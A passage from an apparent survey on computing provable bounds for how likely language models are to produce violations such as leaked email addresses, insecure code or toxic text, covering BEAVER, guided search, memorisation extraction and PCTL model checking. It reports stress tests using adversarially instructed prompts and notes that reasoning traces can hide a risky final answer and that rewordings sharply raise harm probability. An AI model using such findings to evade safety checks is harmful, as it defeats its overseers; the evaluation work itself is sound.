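$$p(t_1 \ldots t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})$$

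With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{160}$ paths of 32 tokens, so no computer can draw the whole tree. Fortunately, a few branches often hold most of the probability. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a program that explores these first:

1. Pick the unresolved branch with the highest probability.
2. If it is an unfinished answer, run one forward pass and add a branch for each possible next token.
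3. If it is a finished answer, have the oracle check it, and count its probability as acceptable or as a violation.
4. Repeat until no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

Suppose a museum is closed on Mondays, a visitor asks whether it is open on Monday, and the oracle rejects any answer that says it is open. In the simplified tree below, the model can begin its answer in only three ways. The last column gives the bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer.

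| Branch | Probability | Result | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | Splits into "No" (0.50), "Yes" (0.30) and "Closed" (0.20) | 0 to 1 |
| "No" | 0.50 | Ends there (0.40) or continues (0.10) | 0 to 1 |
| "No", finished | 0.40 | Acceptable | 0.40 to 1 |
| "Yes" | 0.30 | Ends there (0.24) or continues (0.06) | 0.40 to 1 |
| "Yes", finished | 0.24 | Violation | 0.40 to 0.76 |
| "Closed" | 0.20 | Ends there (0.14) or continues (0.06) | 0.40 to 0.76 |
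| "Closed", finished | 0.14 | Acceptable | 0.54 to 0.76 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the program stops here, after four forward passes. Acceptable answers hold 0.54 of the probability, violations hold 0.24, and the three unresolved branches hold the remaining 0.22. An answer that starts with "Yes" and continues may still correct itself, so the program can't assume anything about these branches. If all of them led to violations, the probability of an acceptable answer would be 0.54, and if none did, it would be 0.76. In general, if $A$ is the set of answers found acceptable and $V$ the set of violations found,

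$$\sum_{s \in A} p(s) \;\le\; P(\text{acceptable}) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{s \in V} p(s)$$

The bounds are sound after every step, so a tester can stop at any time. BEAVER discards very improbable tokens to keep the tree manageable. It adds their probability to the upper bound, so that bound remains valid.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no order of exploration reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than taking the most probable branch first. A branch can't be more probable than its parent, so this order never uses a pass on a branch whose probability is below the tolerance. A different order can settle whether a prompt is safe in more cases. On code-writing prompts for one model, a rule that favoured areas with earlier violations left 122 of 300 prompts undecided instead of 143, though it used 30% more passes.

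### Results on five models

The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of violation:

- revealing an email address from the public archive of the energy company Enron
- writing C or C++ code that matches a list of insecure patterns
- writing text that a small classifier rates as toxic

Each task had 300 prompts, all with added instructions meant to provoke violations. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the bounds proved that the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe if they proved that it was at most 10%. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts, in that order.

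| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

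The method works best on email addresses, which are short and have few plausible alternatives. On code, it left 46% of the prompts undecided. Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, with 32 prompts running at once.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a program that samples whole answers and uses the exact probability of each new one to update the same bounds. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky. On email addresses, the two programs gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

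Ordinary sampling could also detect these risks, despite the factor of 7.6. Gemma-3-12B assigned at least 68% of its probability to toxic answers on average, and BEAVER used about 595 passes per prompt, enough to sample 19 answers of 32 tokens. If 13 of those were toxic, a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would put the violation rate above 43%, far over the 10% threshold. For violations this common, BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds are certain, while the sampling interval has a 5% chance of error.

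### From one prompt to many

As with Lumos, a tester can draw prompts at random and compute a confidence interval for the share of the whole population that is risky. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts from a population of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of a request and adversarial instructions. For every model, at least 42% of the combinations about email addresses are risky, with 95% confidence. The paper's introduction extends this figure to all three tasks, but in the detailed results the lower limit ranges from 27% to 46% for code and from 14% (Qwen3-4B) to 90% (Gemma-3-12B) for toxic text.

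These shares are lower limits, because undecided prompts count as not risky. If all 104 of Qwen3-4B's undecided toxicity prompts were risky, the share could reach about 58%. Because the population consists of artificial attacks, the figures also don't estimate how often ordinary users would see a violation.

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning is far too long to explore as a tree, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that follows it. In two reasoning models, 22% and 49% of the reasoning texts whose draft code passed the security check led to an answer certified as risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the answer didn't contradict it. Someone who read only the reasoning would still have missed the risk.

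### Searching for rare violations

A violation with a probability of one in a million is far below BEAVER's tolerance of one in 1,000 for code and toxic text. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search directly for such rare violations. They collect examples of harmful and harmless answers and average the network's internal state over each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours branches that are fairly probable and close to this direction. When the oracle flags a partial answer, the program adds that partial answer's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. This assumes that nothing written later can make a harmful beginning harmless.

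The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm because it includes only answers that the model can produce. If the direction guides the search poorly, the bound is lower but still sound. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer, so its interval ran from zero to 5.2%. With the same budget, the guided search gave a lower bound of $4.25 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one answer in 2.4 million. This bound rules out zero, but the true probability could still be 100,000 times higher. In most of the tests, the oracle was a list of forbidden terms, which can also flag a harmless mention.

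This method can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe, because it gives no upper bound below 1. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxic text, it proved 20 prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 47 for BEAVER. On code, the counts were 13 and 18. But the 10% threshold for calling a prompt risky favours BEAVER, and the comparison didn't test the rare violations that guided search was designed to find.

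Researchers use similar lower bounds to measure how likely a model is to reproduce a text it has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) keeps a limited number of probable continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that nearly match the original. This sum is a valid lower bound, but it is zero if the search drops every match. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applied this method to the novel *The Da Vinci Code*. With about as much computation as generating 20 samples, it recovered some passages that 100,000 samples would probably have missed.

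### Properties in temporal logic

Engineers have long used probabilistic model checking to analyse systems that move at random between states, such as communication protocols. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat each partial answer as a state and each new token as a move. The tester writes the property in a temporal logic called PCTL, which has symbols for time as well as probability:

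$$P(F\,\varphi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(G\,\varphi)$$

The first is the probability that $\varphi$ becomes true at some point in the answer, and the second is the probability that it stays true throughout. For example, $\varphi$ might be "the text contains more male than female terms". BEAVER's oracle could check either property from the finished answer. But PCTL also allows nested probabilities, as in "at every point, the chance of returning to the topic is at least 90%", and no oracle can decide that from a single answer.

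The program LLMChecker keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a total probability $\alpha$ and a maximum number $k$, and sends the rest to a single end state. When Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens, the program computed a probability of 0.0365 that male terms would come to outnumber female ones, and 0.0030 for the reverse. Building and checking the first model, which had about 255,000 states, took more than 13 hours.

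Such results, which Gross and colleagues describe as exact, are exact only for the shortened tree. With the $\alpha = 0.8$ used here, five steps may retain as little as $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the full probability, and less if the limit $k$ cuts off more. For a property that must become true at some point, the result is a lower bound on the full model's probability, so a result of zero doesn't prove the event is impossible. BEAVER avoids this problem by reporting the discarded probability as part of the gap between its bounds.

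In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tree to compare four models that had each refused all 100 harmful requests under deterministic decoding. The probability of a harmful continuation in the tree was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. Models that refuse the same requests can therefore differ greatly in this probability. However, each tree had at most two tokens per step and eight steps, so a judge model had to decide whether an answer was harmful from its first eight tokens. A figure may also be low only because the tree left out much of the probability.

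### Why the bounds are limited

All of these methods need the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can use them on open models but usually not on commercial services. The bounds also apply only to particular decoding settings. BEAVER's main results are for sampling at a temperature of 1. When Wadhwa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded improbable tokens, the number of undecided code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and nearly all of the newly decided prompts were classified as safe. A developer should therefore verify the model under the settings that users will get. The token probabilities also varied slightly between runs, enough to change the verdict on three to six prompts in 300, so a proof holds only for the probabilities that the program received.

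Longer answers are much harder to cover because they can differ in more ways. BEAVER capped answers at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, so it did not count violations beyond those lengths. Even with this cap, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 for Qwen3-4B on code increased the number of passes per prompt from about 220 to 6,100, while the average gap between the bounds fell only from 0.39 to 0.15. If this trend continued, reducing the gap to 0.01 would take roughly 100 million passes per prompt. Proving that violations are rarer than one in a million is therefore impractical for most prompts.

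A sound bound on the oracle's verdicts can still misstate the probability of a bad answer, because the oracle makes mistakes. The privacy oracle flags any address on its list, even one that the model guessed from the person's name. In an earlier test on toxic text, raising the classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318.

The most important limitation for robustness is that each tree applies to only one exact prompt. Rewording the prompt changes the token probabilities from the first branch onwards, so the old bounds no longer apply. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, and these often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of harm rose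 from 0.0002 to 0.45. Gross and colleagues found that replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" gave much higher probabilities of male-biased text than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

A tester with a short list of rewordings can bound the probability of a bad answer for each one, and the largest bound covers the worst case on the list. A long text has far too many possible rewordings to bound them all this way. Sampling them isn't enough either, because an attacker needs only one bad wording that the sample missed. Proofs over input regions cover many inputs at once, but they have worked only for outputs much simpler than generated text, where a proof would have to track the whole region through every new token.
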